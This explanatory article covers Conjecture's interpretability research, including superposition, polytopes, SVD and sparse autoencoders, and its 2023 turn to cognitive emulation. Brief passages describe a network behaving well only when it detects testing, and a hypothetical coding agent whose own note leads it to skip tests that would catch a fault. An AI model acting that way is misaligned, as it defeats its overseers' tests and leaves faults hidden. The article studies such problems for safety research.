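# Conjecture's 2023 shift from interpretability research to cognitive emulation

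## Conjecture and the problem of networks nobody can read

Conjecture was a London company that worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their builders intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022. One of its first lines of research was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. In February 2023 the company announced a different primary agenda called cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI systems designed to reason in human-like steps that their builders understand. Both approaches respond to the difficulty of understanding neural networks, which comes from the way engineers make them.

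### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers that represent a text or an image, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through simple functions. It repeats this over many layers to produce an answer. Engineers choose the layout of the arithmetic, but an optimisation procedure sets all the weights. GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model that Leahy and Black worked on before Conjecture, has about 20 billion of them.

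That procedure starts from random weights. It runs the network on some examples, scores how wrong the answers are, works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the score better or worse, and shifts all the weights slightly in the helpful direction. Then it repeats the process with more examples, a great many times. Written out, it searches for weights θ that make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

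L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here n is the number of training examples, x_i is one of them, y_i is the right answer for it, f_θ(x_i) is the network's answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the gap between the two. The loss depends only on the network's answers to the training examples, so two sets of weights that give the same answers get the same loss, even if they compute those answers differently or would respond differently to other inputs. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, which makes training favour some solutions over others, but this doesn't specify a goal or procedure either.

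The result is an opaque network. People can observe its behaviour but do not understand its internal computation. Anyone who has the model's file can print every weight in it, but the printout is billions of unlabelled numbers. In an ordinary program, a programmer can point to the line that produces a given result. Leahy has compared training to growing a program from data. According to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a digest of his interviews and writings, he has also conceded that it is an exaggeration to say researchers have no idea at all what happens inside. They have partial tools but lack a reliable causal account of why a large model gives one response and not another.

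### Two networks with the same score

Suppose an engineer trains two networks to steer a cart through mazes, rewarding each one whenever the cart reaches the exit. In every training maze, a green lamp hangs over the exit. Both networks earn perfect scores, and both pass again on a thousand new mazes from the same generator.

Network A has learned to steer its cart towards exits, and Network B has learned to steer towards green lamps. These are their goals, where "goal" means whatever a network's outputs reliably bring about across different situations. As long as the lamp and the exit are in the same place, the two carts can make the same moves at every step, and neither the training score nor the thousand test mazes can distinguish the networks. If somebody then builds a maze with the lamp over a dead end, Network A steers its cart to the exit, while Network B steers skilfully to the dead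 end and stops there.

Inner alignment is the problem of making the goals a network learns match the goals it was trained on. The engineer trained both networks to reach exits, but only network A learned that goal. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing the right training goal. If the engineer had wanted the cart to avoid scratching the walls but had forgotten to reward that, even network A would have learned the wrong goal.

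The engineer could easily have exposed network B by moving the lamp, but only after suspecting that the lamp mattered. A maze has perhaps a dozen features that could stand in for the exit, but nobody can list all the such features in the text used to train a large language model. Alignment researchers also worry about a harder case, which they call deception, where a capable network might distinguish a test from real use and behave well only in the test. More tests of the same kind would then add little, since trustworthy and untrustworthy networks would both behave well in them.

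### What interpretability hopes to add

Mechanistic interpretability aims to understand a network's computation well enough to predict its behaviour on inputs that no behavioural test has covered. With the maze networks, a researcher would look for the part of network B that becomes active when green appears in view, trace how its output affects the steering, and then switch that part off to see whether the cart still finds the exit. If it doesn't, the researcher has good evidence that B relies on the lamp, and can predict the failure at the dead end before anyone builds that maze.

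Researchers have done something like this on a small scale. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, described a network trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 makes 2. Nanda gave the network no method for this and trained it only to reduce cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the network puts less probability on the right answer. Nanda then studied the weights and found that the network had learned to add using trigonometry.

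It works roughly as follows. The network turns each of the two numbers, a and b, into an angle, which it represents by a sine and a cosine. It then adds the angles by way of a school identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The number w sets how far each hour turns the angle. For every possible answer c, the network computes a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct hour. It does this for several values of w and adds the scores, so that a wrong answer that scores well for one value scores poorly for another.

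A table of memorised sums could have given the same answers on the training examples but failed on pairs of numbers left out of them. The two procedures would have had the same training score, but Nanda found out from the weights which one the network had learned. Nanda concluded only that mechanistic understanding is possible "at least in some contexts". In this case, the network was tiny and had one exact mathematical task, and a person could recognise its algorithm. It does not follow that a researcher could do the same for a model with billions of weights, trained on a large part of the internet, or find a clearly defined goal in it.

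Interpretability research grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, as Robert Wiblin noted when introducing his interview with Nanda. By then Nanda had concluded that the field's most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, was probably dead. Conjecture started in the spring of 2022, some time before Nanda reached that conclusion, and its founders thought reading large networks was a sensible bet.

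### The company and its first plans

Conjecture came out of EleutherAI, an online volunteer collective that built large language models and gave them away. Leahy and Black had helped found it in 2020. Conjecture's *Our Story* credits EleutherAI with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, each the largest openly available language model of its kind at its release, and also describes it as an early place for discussing the risks of such models. According to Antoine Buteau, Leahy later said he started a company partly because volunteers are hard to keep on slow, difficult work. In a November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture (2022) put the starting team at three founders and five early employees. Most of the founders and early staff had come from EleutherAI.

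The founders chose a for-profit company over the alternatives they had considered. In its launch announcement of 8 April, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, Conjecture (2022) argued that a business with products to sell could raise money quickly, pick investors who supported its mission and offer researchers several years of security. The backers included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, and the founders kept complete control. The company had not decided what to sell. A footnote suggested access to useful models, interpretability tools or another software service, and added that the company did not intend to push the frontier of AI capabilities and did not think it would need to do so to make a profit.

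Conjecture based its research plan on a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would arrive soon. It generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger networks with more data and computing power will keep becoming more capable. It also thought the first AGI would probably use existing architectures and learning methods. On those assumptions, AGI would be built from opaque networks, so someone needed to learn to understand them.

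Three lines of work followed. In the first, Conjecture's researchers proposed treating models like GPT as simulators, which can produce many kinds of coherent text and many characters within it, rather than as agents with their own goals. If that is right, asking what "the model" wants may be the wrong question, since the characters it produces can have different goals. The second line was mechanistic interpretability, following the example of Chris Olah and David Bau, two established researchers in the field. But Conjecture meant to focus less on tracing individual circuits, the small groups of connected units that carry out one function, and more on insights that would still hold in networks with many billions of weights. Its examples were finding and editing a stored fact inside a language model, training one model to label the parts of another, and identifying the general algorithms a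 model uses to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

The third line of work was the history and philosophy of alignment research, including ideas that the field might have dropped too soon. Alongside it, Adam Shimi, an independent researcher who had joined the company, was to run an incubator for people with new approaches. Interpretability was therefore only one part of Conjecture's initial plan. But in April 2022 the whole plan concerned the kind of networks that everybody was already training, and it did not propose building a different kind of system.

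### The infohazard policy

EleutherAI had released its models for anyone to use, but Conjecture kept its work private unless it had a reason to publish. It was worried about infohazards, by which it meant information that could speed up the arrival of AGI if it spread. Alignment research can produce infohazards by accident, because somebody who finds out how a network works may also find out how to make it work better.

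Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (July 2022) set rules to address this worry. It applies only to AGI capabilities and expressly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Code that trains networks faster counts as an infohazard, as does a theory that leads to such code. Staff may not even let outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for faster training, because the company's interest could draw attention to it.

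Every project was classified as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project and only members of agreed groups could know about a private one, while anyone could know about a public one. Each secret or private project had a written list of who had access. New work that could conceivably advance capabilities started as secret. Making a private project public required the agreement of everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Leahy, as infohazard coordinator, had access to everything. Anyone who leaked information intentionally, including senior leaders, would be dismissed immediately.

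Conjecture's policy was to keep secrets within small groups even inside the company, and it gave the arithmetic behind this when it posted the policy online. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that the 30 people act independently, which colleagues in one office do not, but a secret is still more likely to leak when more people know it.

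Conjecture hoped that other organisations would copy the policy, but by November 2022 it knew of none that had publicly committed to anything similar and only one that had done so privately. The policy makes the company's research harder to judge because it holds back work that might make networks more capable, which could include some of the most useful insights into how they function. A thin public record is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it would be for a laboratory that published everything. Conjecture's own assessments of its progress deserve more attention for the same reason, since they came from people who could see the unpublished work.

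### Timeline

- March 2022: Leahy, Black and Alfour found Conjecture.
- 23 November 2022: Conjecture publishes a critical retrospective on its first eight months.
- 25 February 2023: Conjecture presents cognitive emulation as its new primary safety proposal, in a post that Longterm Wiki lists under this date.
- March 2023: Leahy gives a talk at MIT on the limits of interpretability as a route to safe AGI.
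- 29 August 2023: Leahy publishes the talk online as *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*.
- 2 December 2024: Conjecture publishes its roadmap for "cognitive software", a later form of the cognitive emulation plan.
- March 2026: Leahy, the chief executive, announces that Conjecture is drawing to a close and that he is joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of superintelligent AI.

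## What Conjecture's interpretability research tried and found

Most of the interpretability work that Conjecture published in 2022 concerned what to look at inside a network. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single number that one layer computes from the numbers in the layer before it. But many neurons do not stand for one recognisable thing, such as a floppy ear or a French word. If they all did, researchers could label them and trace how each one affects the next.

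### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually notice it when they collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and find that these fall into separate groups. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives like "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. A researcher who sees that neuron become active can't tell which of these caused it.

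One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across several neurons. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles to each other, so a third feature has to overlap with the first two.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

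A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the value of neuron 1 and the second is the value of neuron 2. Neuron 1 is polysemantic, since all three features change it, and its value is −0.5 for both B and C. But a later layer can still recover the features. For each feature, it multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the products to get a score. When only A is present, the scores are 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. The layer then applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This gives 1, 0 and 0, the correct values for A, B and C.

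This stops working when features occur together. When A and B are both present, the neurons' values are (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer recovers only half of each feature. When all three are present, the directions cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

Training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. One experiment used 20 features of varying importance and 5 neurons. A network without a ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU did the same when all the features were always present. As the features became rarer, it stored more than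 five, first by giving pairs of features opposite directions and then in more complicated arrangements. Elhage and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

If superposition is common in real networks, it hinders a safety check that depends on listing every feature in a network. With a complete list, a researcher could test claims about all the features, for instance that none of them breaks a certain rule. Anthropic's researchers hoped this would lead to what they called "enumerative safety". For the network that steered towards green lamps instead of exits, the list would include the lamp even if the researcher had never suspected it. In Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a summary of discussions across the field, the interpretability team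 warned that solving superposition would probably not be enough. A network might give a direction one meaning when its values are small and another when they are large, so a list of directions could make an unsafe network look safe.

### Dividing the input space into regions

Black and colleagues had already studied this problem of size. In a linear network, doubling all the values in a layer doubles the scores for the possible answers and leaves their order unchanged, but in a network with ReLUs it can push later neurons above zero and change the computation. When the researchers scaled up the values that InceptionV1 had computed for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, so the same direction had a different meaning at a larger size.

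Their proposal was to describe a network by the regions into which its neurons divide the space of possible inputs. A very small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons. The first neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), the second computes ReLU(y − 1), and the output is the first plus twice the second. The first neuron is on when x is greater than 1, and the second is on when y is greater than 1. This gives four regions, and in each of them the network reduces to one simple formula:

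| Region | Neurons on (1) or off (0) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 | 00 | 0 |
| x > 1, y ≤ 1 | 10 | x − 1 |
| x ≤ 1, y > 1 | 01 | 2y − 2 |
| x > 1, y > 1 | 11 | x + 2y − 3 |

The point (0.8, 0.6) is in region 00, where the output is 0. Doubling it gives (1.6, 1.2), which has the same direction but is in region 11, where the output is 1.

Larger networks work the same way in many more dimensions. Each neuron adds a boundary, and boundaries from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones. The resulting flat-sided regions are called polytopes. Their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a real network has too many to list, but the pattern of which neurons are on identifies the region that contains a given input. Black and colleagues recorded this pattern as a string of ones and zeros that they called a spline code. Neighbouring regions have codes that differ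 in one position, and unless some weights are unusually large, the network treats inputs in both regions much alike. Black and colleagues therefore suggested that a feature might be a group of nearby regions rather than a direction.

If this idea was right, small regions should each have one meaning. To test this, they ran a clustering algorithm on the activations (the values of the neurons) of InceptionV1 and GPT-2 and looked at the inputs in each cluster. Most clusters had a single theme, such as one type of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. They also found meaningful clusters using only the spline codes, which don't record how active each neuron is. However, when they used a standard statistical method to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT2-Small, these mostly had a single meaning too. The clusters are good evidence that regions have meaning, but they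 don't show that regions are better units than well-chosen directions.

Black and colleagues next tested whether the boundaries help separate classes. A network that needs to tell dogs from cars should place more boundaries between a dog and a car than between two dogs. For pairs of images, they counted the positions in which the two spline codes differed and divided by the distance between the activations, because images of different classes tend to be further apart and would cross more boundaries anyway. In the trained InceptionV1, boundaries were less dense between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). It grew in layers closer to the output and did not appear in an untrained network.

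Finally, they scaled activations up and down to see whether the network changed its answer where boundaries were dense. They found a dense shell of boundaries between the original activations and zero, roughly halfway along in the examples they plotted. But when they scaled the activations up, the network often changed its answer in places with few boundaries. So boundaries seemed to mark how small a pattern could get before its meaning changed, but not how large it could get.

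Unlike directions, regions describe a ReLU network exactly. But Black and colleagues could not find a way to break the regions down into features that a person could understand one at a time. Their account also fits language models less well, because GPT-2 replaces the ReLU with a smooth function, which blurs the boundaries between regions, and because its attention layers multiply values from different words together. They wrote that they were not sure whether the approach was worth its drawbacks. Conjecture soon judged its current practical use to be negligible.

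### Reading directions from the weights

The 64 directions in GPT2-Small suggested that simpler tools might still reveal a lot about language models. In another 2022 project, Conjecture's researchers looked for meaningful directions in the model's weights. Weights stay fixed after training, so this analysis does not require running the model on large amounts of text.

They used singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix M (a rectangular table of weights) into a sum of simple parts:

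M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along one direction, v, multiplies it by a number, s, and outputs the result along another direction, u. The parts are ordered from the largest s to the smallest, so the first ones have the strongest effect. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) mixes its two inputs, but it triples the vector (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Those two directions, with strengths 3 and 1, describe the matrix more simply than its four entries do.

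GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that keeps a list of numbers for each token, or piece of text, and updates it in a series of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Conjecture's researchers took the matrices that determine what an attention head adds to the list, as well as the input and output matrices of the MLPs, and decomposed them into directions. Each direction had as many numbers as a token's list, so the researchers could apply GPT-2's final step, which turns that list into scores for about 50,000 tokens. They then checked whether the highest-scoring tokens for each direction had anything in common.

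The directions often had recognizable themes. In one late attention head of GPT2-Medium, separate directions corresponded to words for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, a single direction had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. The researchers repeated the procedure on random matrices and found no such themes, so the themes came from the trained weights, not the method.

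To decide which directions had a clear theme, the researchers labelled 960 directions in GPT2-Medium by hand, 40 from each of the 24 MLP input matrices, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one idea, and rejected it if it mixed several. They then automated the labelling for GPT2-Small, Medium and Large by prompting a version of GPT-3 to propose a theme for each list of tokens, then prompting it again to check the proposal. By this measure, about 70 to 80% of the first 30 directions were interpretable.

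That percentage depends heavily on the judge. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the checking step only partly corrected this. The researchers had no right answers to compare against and sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own. In the hand labels, the strongest and weakest directions were less interpretable than those in the middle, but this pattern did not appear in the automatic labels. Later layers were easier to read than earlier ones under both methods.

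A better test of an interpretation is whether it predicts the effect of a change. The researchers subtracted the "fire" part from its matrix and gave the model a prompt that called for "fire". The probability of that word fell much more than when they removed other parts, and removing the "ice" part raised it. This is the most concrete result in Conjecture's work of 2022, because the researchers could predict the edit's effect from the label. But removing a part from one place rarely changed what the model wrote, apparently because many other parts of the network contributed to the same answer.

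Other researchers have continued with the technique. *Beyond Components* (NeurIPS 2025) uses it to separate different computations inside a single attention head or MLP. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) applies it to MLP weights as an alternative that takes less compute than training extra networks. But singular value decomposition splits a matrix that acts on 256 numbers into at most 256 parts, which all have to be at right angles to each other. If superposition packs thousands of overlapping features into those 256 numbers, the technique cannot list them.

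### Sparse autoencoders

To find more features than there are neurons, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried training a second network. They described the first results in December 2022 in Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of another network, re-expresses them as a few active features out of many, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. It has two steps:

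Encoder: c = ReLU(Wx + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dc

Here x is the list of activations, with h numbers in it. The encoder turns it into a longer list c, with J numbers, which gives the strength of each candidate feature. The columns of D are the directions of those features, each with length 1, and together they form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up to get x̂, the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise this loss:

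L = (1/h) ‖x − x̂‖² + (α/J) (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_J)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows why this might find the right directions. Suppose one dictionary contains A, B, C and a spare entry that stays at zero, and another contains the neurons' own directions, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). When feature B appears, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). The first dictionary reconstructs them from one entry with strength 1, while the second needs two entries with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. Both reconstructions are perfect, but with α at 0.1 the first dictionary has a loss of 0.025 and the second about 0.034. The first also has the lower loss for C, and the two have equal losses for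 A. Over many examples, training should therefore favour the dictionary that contains the actual features.

The penalty also makes the method systematically underestimate strengths. In the same example, the first dictionary can lower its loss a little further by giving B a strength of 0.975 instead of 1, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Sharkey later listed this underestimation among the method's unsolved problems.

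Sharkey, Braun and Millidge began with artificial data, whose true features they knew. The features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and each data point was a sum of about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. To score a dictionary, they found the entry closest to each true feature, measured the cosine of the angle between the two (1 when the directions match exactly), and averaged the results over all 512 features.

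The autoencoder recovered nearly all of the true features when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3 and the dictionary was one to eight times as large as the true number of features. This surprised the researchers, who had expected to need a more elaborate method. With too small a penalty, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well from the wrong features, so a low reconstruction error was not a reliable sign of success.

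That was a problem for real networks, where nobody knows the true features, so the researchers came up with indirect signs. On the artificial data, a dictionary that was too large contained dead entries, which never became active. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed with each other when they had found the true features, since only one set of features is correct and wrong sets can differ in many ways. The researchers also looked for a range of α over which the loss barely changed.

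They then applied the method to a six-layer language model with 31 million weights, which they had trained on Wikipedia. The signs looked different from those on the artificial data. Dictionaries of different sizes never reached an average similarity much above 0.4, so they contained largely different features. Even the largest dictionary, with over 100,000 entries, had no dead ones. The researchers took this as very weak evidence that the model might hold more than 100,000 features in a space of 256 dimensions. If so, reading the largest models in this way might cost more than training them. Because of this possible cost, the interpretability team was already finding it "increasingly attractive" to build models without superposition.

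Some of the trouble probably came from the experiment rather than the language model. In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the work on a much smaller model, with 64 neurons in the layer they studied, and reported the results in *Minor sparse coding update*. The results looked far more like those from the artificial data, and the researchers suspected they had not trained the earlier autoencoders for long enough. They tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of which would be easy to label. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to Greek letters, and another to the 9 in dates such as 1950. In a random sample of 31 features, they marked six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure of 100,000, because many readers had taken it more seriously than its caveats warranted.

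### Sparse autoencoders since 2023

Two teams developed the method further in 2023. Sharkey, who had by then left Conjecture, supervised one of them. The other was at Anthropic, where researchers had been working on a similar idea before the interim report came out. The Anthropic team trained on 8 billion data points, compared with about 15 million at Conjecture, and extracted many features that people could recognise. Sharkey guessed that the report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. Researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on large models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.

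The results on practical tasks were disappointing. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways that had not appeared in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, was nearly perfect. Classifiers that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept them as a tool for exploring data and models. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raised the separate worry that standard quality scores were broadly similar for trained transformers and for random ones that had learned nothing.

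*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four modern designs on artificial data with 32 features per dimension, compared with Conjecture's two, and with some features far rarer than others. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, but the best recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Conjecture's success on artificial data therefore depended on an easier problem than real networks are likely to pose. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as well as fully trained ones, at 0.87 and 0.90 respectively for interpretability.

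Researchers still use and refine the method. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares new variants with existing ones. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a model of patients' disease histories. The autoencoder rebuilt the model's activations far more accurately than four other sparse methods, but simply applying a threshold to individual neurons gave features that were easier to capture in explicit rules than the autoencoder's.

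## The reasons Conjecture gave for doing less interpretability

Conjecture did not explain its move away from interpretability in any one place. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the February post that introduced the new agenda, does not announce that interpretability work would stop or argue against doing it. Conjecture recommended there "mining current level systems" for insights into alignment before anyone pushed capabilities further. It also named Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at Anthropic, among the people who had proposed similar ideas.

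Three months earlier, interpretability was still part of Conjecture's plan. In its November 2022 retrospective, Leahy, Black, Alfour and their colleague Chris Scammell wrote that they were drafting an agenda to combine interpretability with research on language models, epistemology and research tools. They also thought the interpretability team was speeding up, since it had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six. The team published its sparse autoencoder report the next month.

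Commenters on the February post, *Cognitive Emulation*, drew very different conclusions from it. One guessed that the new agenda would involve a great deal of mechanistic interpretability, with researchers explaining one part of a language model after another until little remained opaque. Another expected the opposite and was disappointed, because they thought a small organisation contributes most by making components that others can use, such as Conjecture's interpretability work, and that the new agenda was disconnected from everybody else's. A third found interpretability somewhat more promising than cognitive emulation but thought somebody should perhaps try something else, since so many people were already working on interpretability. The commenters could not determine how much interpretability the agenda would involve because Conjecture had kept most of the technical details private.

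In 2023 Sharkey and Braun, two of the three researchers behind the sparse autoencoder report, were working on interpretability at Apollo Research, according to its job advertisement *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*. In February 2024, on Conjecture's second anniversary, Leahy wrote that the company was "all in" on cognitive emulation and listed interpretability among the approaches it had tried during "many months of dead ends". He dated the first ideas for cognitive emulation to the late summer of 2022, before the retrospective and before Conjecture published its work on singular value decomposition and sparse autoencoders. Those results therefore probably did not prompt the idea, although they may have affected how much effort the company moved to it.

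The main sources for Conjecture's reasons are the retrospective and the talk that Leahy, the chief executive, gave at MIT in March 2023, a month after Conjecture announced the new agenda. The talk is good evidence of what Leahy believed at the time, but it was about interpretability in general and is not an account of how the company made its decision.

### New affordances and short timelines

In the retrospective, Conjecture's leaders judged interpretability research by its affordances, which they defined as "concrete things we can do differently" after a breakthrough. A method for finding the green lamp inside the maze network and removing its influence on the steering would be a new affordance if nobody could do that before. A new way to describe the network would not count until somebody could use it to do something.

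The polytope framework had no clear implications for how to interpret a network better. Conjecture's leaders called its practical use at the time negligible, though they allowed that it might bring later uses closer. They also criticised Conjecture's 2022 argument that a capable AI system might defeat interpretability tools, for addressing conceptual rather than technical problems. They wrote that their research had not produced any new methods for making neural networks more interpretable.

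This mattered so much to Conjecture because it expected AGI soon and thought it had to move "significantly faster than traditional science" to solve alignment in time. To see how much a deadline can change the value of research, suppose a line of research has a 5% chance each year of producing a usable method. Its chance of success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, over 20 years, but only 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, over five. A funder willing to wait 20 years might support the research, while someone who expects AGI in five would look for something better.

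However, a 23% chance is a reason to leave interpretability only if the alternative has a better chance, and Conjecture's leaders did not compare interpretability with cognitive emulation in the retrospective. They criticized the rest of their work about as harshly. They had found the simulator research much slower than expected, thought their work on epistemology had mostly pointed at the hard problem without making progress on it, and decided not to run the incubator again. To fix these problems, they planned to work faster on a single agenda and publish rougher results. The affordance standard therefore explains their dissatisfaction, but not why they cut back on interpretability in particular.

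The new agenda would not have passed the same test in February 2023. Conjecture had published neither a working system nor a method that others could try. It also accepted that building AGI by composing simpler systems would be slower than training large opaque ones. Leahy later wrote that the company needed another year of incremental work before it was sure of the direction. It is reasonable to demand less of a young idea than of a project that has taken up most of a year, since the idea has had less time to produce results, although interpretability was a young field too.

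Conjecture also made mistakes that had little to do with interpretability. By its own account, it spent too long revising the polytope paper and slowed its progress by spending a few months making its research easier for funders to understand. A new team working this way for eight months could easily have produced few affordances even in a promising field.

In reply to Conjecture's retrospective, Neel Nanda wrote that there was "so much low-hanging fruit in mechanistic interpretability". He thought he could probably work on one of these small problems for a day and find something worth a rough blog post. He also thought that organisations outside academia were well placed to publish such work. Academics have a reason to keep partial results private because they can lose credit if a rival publishes first, but most of Conjecture's staff did not have academic careers to protect.

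This only partly answers the affordance argument, because a field can have many easy problems left without any of them leading to a method that would make an advanced system safer. Nanda did not present his point as a rebuttal. He was agreeing with Conjecture's proposal to publish short experiments, and he also broadly agreed that the company had not yet done anything that reached the core of the alignment problem. Even people who promoted the field were uncertain about its prospects. *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, an overview of the field's main frontiers, included the warning that "possibly the entire project is doomed".

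Alex Flint, another commenter, questioned whether faster work would help. He wrote that alignment research had a record of being "a long slow slog", and that the people who had made real progress seemed to have done so by staring at a problem for long periods. He asked how Conjecture chose what to do in each of its two-week sprints. If Flint was right, short timelines may have pushed the company towards a way of working that was less likely to produce the insight it needed. Ben Pace, who had hosted Conjecture's staff during a visit to California, was more encouraging. He had been 87% confident that the company would be less competent at alignment than it turned out to be, and he welcomed its distinction between publishing work it liked and making progress.

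The affordance standard is hard to apply early, as the later history of sparse autoencoders shows. In December 2022 the method offered very little that anyone could use. By early 2026, Anthropic was using sparse autoencoder features as one of its "practical tools" for investigating a new model before release. Google DeepMind's disappointing results in 2025 mean the method is not a clear success, but it would have been premature to call it "negligible" at the end of 2022.

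Anthropic's interpretability team has since adopted a similar standard of quick, usable results, but it changed the kind of interpretability it does instead of leaving the field. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It studies why models misbehave and tries to catch misbehaviour that does not show up in their written reasoning.

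### Thinking that takes place outside the network

At MIT, Leahy made a more fundamental objection, which would apply even if interpretability research went well. He expected an AGI to keep learning as it interacted with its environment, and to put "massive parts" of its thinking into that environment. To reason about such a system, a researcher would need a model of the environment as well as the network. He also expected the AGI to think about its own thinking, so the researcher would need a model of thinking and learning too.

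Two short formulas make the point about the environment more exact. Let e_t be everything in the environment that the network can read at step t, and let a_t be the action it takes:

a_t = f_θ(e_t)

e_{t+1} = g(e_t, a_t)

Mechanistic interpretability studies the network, f_θ. To predict the tenth action, a researcher also needs to know the starting point, e₁, and g, which describes how the environment changes after each action. If the system learns as it works, its weights θ also change, and an explanation of the network may be out of date within days.

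A coding agent that keeps a file of notes between sessions might write a note on Monday to skip the slow tests, then read it on Tuesday and skip a test that would have caught a serious fault. A researcher who understood the network perfectly could explain why the agent follows notes in the file, but would have to open the file to explain why it skipped that test.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from November 2022, makes a related argument based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its future state without going through all the steps in between. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position in the distant future without simulating every day until then, but ecologists usually have no such shortcut for an ecosystem. The essay treats a future AGI and its environment as irreducible, like an ecosystem. If that is right,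 the most efficient way to find out what the AGI will do in a particular environment is to run it there.

A simple arithmetic rule illustrates the problem. If a whole number is even, it is halved, and if it is odd, it is tripled and one is added. This repeats until the result is 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, but starting from 27 takes 111 steps and reaches 9,232. Anyone can understand the rule completely, but few people would guess from reading it that the two numbers give such different results.

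Some of the same rule's behavior can be predicted without running it, which limits the argument. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so an odd number is never followed by another odd one. One commenter on the essay made a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Nobody can predict its individual moves without running it, but somebody who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation inside an AI that checks whether the AI is still in training, change the result, and see whether the AI starts behaving badly. The essay's author agreed that such coarse predictions were possible but remained somewhat pessimistic about them.

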